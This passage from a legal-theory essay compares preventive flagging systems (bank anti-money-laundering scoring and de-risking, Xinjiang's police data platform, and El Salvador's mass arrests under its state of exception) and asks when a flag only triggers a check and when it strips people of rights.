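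A banking group may also analyse a payment in one country with a model trained on data from several others, and pass the customer's rating to its branches elsewhere. If the group then delays her payments or drops her as a customer, it is hard to tell who made the decision. The bank is formally responsible but may be unable to explain the model, the software company has no dealings with her, and the regulator that demanded the monitoring seldom sees how the monitoring works.

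The article is a work of legal theory and contains no figures on how often this happens. Banks also close accounts without machine learning. British banks told their regulator they had ended about 45,000 customer relationships over financial crime concerns in 2016–17 and about 343,000 in 2021–22. Some of those customers were certainly fraudsters, but the figures do not show how many were not, or how many a program had picked out.

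Banks have a strong reason to be overcautious, because a bank can be fined enormous sums for missing a money launderer but loses only a little business by dropping an honest customer. Some banks therefore drop whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, rather than assess each one. This is called de-risking.

### Losing an account without a reason

The ban on telling customers that their bank has reported them makes sense in some cases, since a launderer who knew would move the money. But the ban also applies to an innocent customer, who may receive a letter closing her account without any explanation she could respond to.

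Recent reforms mostly do not address this problem. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. EU law gives residents a right to a basic account, but a bank must refuse to open one if doing so would break money-laundering rules, and it may then withhold the reason.

The EU's Court of Justice gave people another way to challenge a score in 2023, when it ruled that a SCHUFA credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Data protection law restricts such decisions and entitles people to have a human reconsider them. Pavlidis and colleagues think the ruling matters for financial surveillance too, because a risk score can determine the outcome for a customer before anyone makes a formal decision. They also point out that exemptions for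 financial surveillance can limit these rights. Customers are also unlikely to challenge a score if they do not know it exists.

A person whose bank closes her account after flagging her is not an enemy in Jakobs' sense, because she keeps her money and can sue the bank or try another one. Losing the account is still a serious exclusion when employers and landlords deal only with people who have one. It becomes much worse if other banks refuse her because of the same data.

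### The police platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang is home to about 12 million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. From 2016 the authorities there built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of a phone app that connected officials to the platform. It worked with Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app and find out what it prompted officials to collect and investigate.

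The app listed 36 types of people who needed attention, including those who had gone on a pilgrimage to Mecca without official permission, returned from abroad or collected money for mosques with "enthusiasm". Officials also had to look into residents who used too much electricity, seldom spoke to their neighbours or avoided using their front door. Having WhatsApp or a program for getting around internet censorship counted as suspicious too, although nearly everything described here was lawful.

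Much of the analysis was simple. For example, if someone was driving a car registered to another person, the platform could send an official to find out why. The official questioned the driver, sometimes searched his phone, and entered the answers in the app. In theory, this was the kind of human check that defenders of mass searches rely on.

A leaked internal Chinese bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, shows what happened to people flagged in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The platform listed 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. By comparison, the German search for sleepers led to no criminal proceedings in North Rhine-Westphalia.

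Human Rights Watch later analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, all of whom the platform had flagged. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of the cases, and nothing on the list suggested that even those people had committed or encouraged violence. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

Other leaked police files suggest that in one county, more than 12% of adults from ethnic minorities were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. The files do not show how many of those people the platform had selected, since officials also used quotas, informers and older lists. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that people in the camps had no lawyer and no court to review their detention, and that the treatment of these minorities might amount to crimes against humanity.

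The Chinese government says that the camps were vocational schools, that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019, and that its measures ended a series of terrorist attacks. Such attacks did happen, including a 2014 bombing that killed dozens of people at a market in Ürümqi. They explain why the police would look for bombers, but not why they detained a woman for talking to her sister.

In Xinjiang, officials also calculated people's assurance instead of presuming it, the step for which supporters of the extension claim have the least evidence elsewhere. In 2017 the Associated Press described a form from a neighbourhood in Ürümqi that started each resident at 100 points. Officials took off ten points each for being Uyghur, praying daily and having had a religious education, so in Jakobs' terms a Uyghur resident had less assurance to offer from birth.

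### El Salvador's state of exception

El Salvador has gone almost as far with hardly any algorithms. Its parliament declared a 30-day state of exception on 27 March 2022, after gangs had killed more than 80 people in a few days. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that parliament extended it for the 57th time in November 2026, until 27 December.

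Police and soldiers had by then arrested more than 93,000 people, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the population. Officers made many of these arrests on little evidence. In a joint report of December 2022, Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran group Cristosal found that officers had arrested people because of an anonymous call, a tattoo or the district they lived in. Some officers said their commanders had set daily arrest quotas.

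El Salvador's state of exception suspends a detainee's right to be told why he was arrested and to have a lawyer from the start. Police can hold him for 15 days, instead of three, before he sees a judge. Parliament raised the sentence for belonging to a gang from 3–5 years to 20–30 years and allowed judges in such cases to remain anonymous. A 2023 law let courts try hundreds of people together. In August 2026 one court sentenced 69 people to up to 85 years each, according to La Hora's *Justicia de El Salvador condena a 69 pandilleros* (2026).

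Almost 82,000 of the 93,000 detainees were still waiting for a trial in autumn 2026, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Casi 82 mil detenidos en la “guerra” antipandillas de El Salvador*. Human rights groups also complain that the authorities hold prisoners incommunicado, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. A man whose neighbour denounced him out of spite may therefore not know what he is accused of or who accused him, and may have no trial date.

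President Nayib Bukele has admitted that the police arrested innocent people. In November 2024 he said the authorities had already released 8,000 of them, about one in ten of everyone arrested by then. Releasing prisoners corrects the mistake, but only after they have lost months or years. Local groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody.

### The fall in homicides

El Salvador's government has a much stronger defence than China's because the danger was obvious. Gangs controlled many neighbourhoods, extorted shopkeepers and bus drivers, and killed people who refused to pay or who entered a rival gang's territory. Witnesses were too frightened to testify, so ordinary trials often failed. Officially recorded homicides fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024, and Salvadorans re-elected Bukele in 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

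Critics dispute both the official homicide figures and the cause of their decline. The count leaves out killings by the police and army, and deaths in prison. Homicides had also been falling for years, from about 6,650 in 2015 to roughly half that in 2018, before Bukele took office. About five sixths of the fall between 2015 and 2024 came before the state of exception.

The newspaper *El Faro* reported that Bukele's government had secretly bargained with the gangs to keep killings down, and that the massacre of March 2022 followed the collapse of that deal. The US Treasury made a similar accusation in 2021, when it imposed sanctions on two Salvadoran officials. Bukele denies there was a deal.

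The earlier decline cannot explain the whole fall in homicides since 2022. A secret deal might reduce killings, but it would leave the gangs in control of their streets, and they lost that control only after the mass arrests. The arrests therefore probably caused much of the fall. But the police may not have needed to arrest 93,000 people, or hold them for 15 days before they saw a judge. Locking up most of the real gang members would have reduced homicides nearly as much, whether or not the police also arrested innocent people because of their tattoos.

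Jakobs would presumably say that El Salvador was bound to end up with enemy criminal law, as he said of Colombia. But he did not want that law to reach ordinary citizens. In El Salvador, the same rules apply to a gang leader who has committed twenty murders and to a bricklayer whom someone named in a phone call, and a court may take years to tell them apart.

### When a flag takes away rights

| | US watchlists | Bank monitoring | Xinjiang platform | El Salvador |
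|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before a violent or other harmful deed | Yes, on reasonable suspicion | Yes, on a rule or pattern | Yes, often on lawful behaviour | Yes, on suspected gang membership |
| Severity | From a few minutes' delay to a flying ban | From a delayed payment to a closed account | Months or years in a camp | 20 to 30 years for membership |
| Language of combat | Counterterrorism | "Combating" money laundering | A "strike hard" campaign | A "war" on gangs |
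| Procedural rights | Late and partial reasons, then a court | Often no reasons | No lawyer or court in the camps | Long detention before a group trial |
| Exclusion | From air travel, for some | From a bank, sometimes from banking | From nearly all of ordinary life | From nearly all of ordinary life |

All four systems act early and use the language of combat, so a bank's measures differ from a camp's mainly in how severe they are and what chance people have to contest them.

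Governments have confined people on a massive scale both with and without algorithms. Xinjiang's platform flagged people automatically, while Salvadoran police relied on telephone calls and tattoos. Software made it easier to find tens of thousands of people whom nobody had complained about, and so did quotas and anonymous tips.

Human review of each flag is not enough either. Officials in Xinjiang visited and questioned the people on their lists. But their superiors wanted detentions and no court could overrule them, so an official could safely send someone to a camp but took a risk by clearing him. Reviewers of European passenger data can discard most matches because they lose nothing by letting a traveller go and the law requires reasonable suspicion before they pass his name on.

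A flag leads only to a check if officials must find something more against the person before he loses anything important, and if someone outside their organisation can make them show what they found. It removes rights if the flag alone is enough and the person must prove his innocence afterwards, when he may not get a hearing. The No Fly List and the closing of bank accounts lie in between. Both take something important away first, but an American on the No Fly List can at least demand a reply and go to court, which is more than many bank customers can do in practice.

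The same rule can therefore have very different results. Officials in many countries might reasonably wonder why a man is driving a car registered to someone else. If the police may only question him, he can explain that it belongs to his brother and drive on, but in Xinjiang he could be detained even after giving the same answer.
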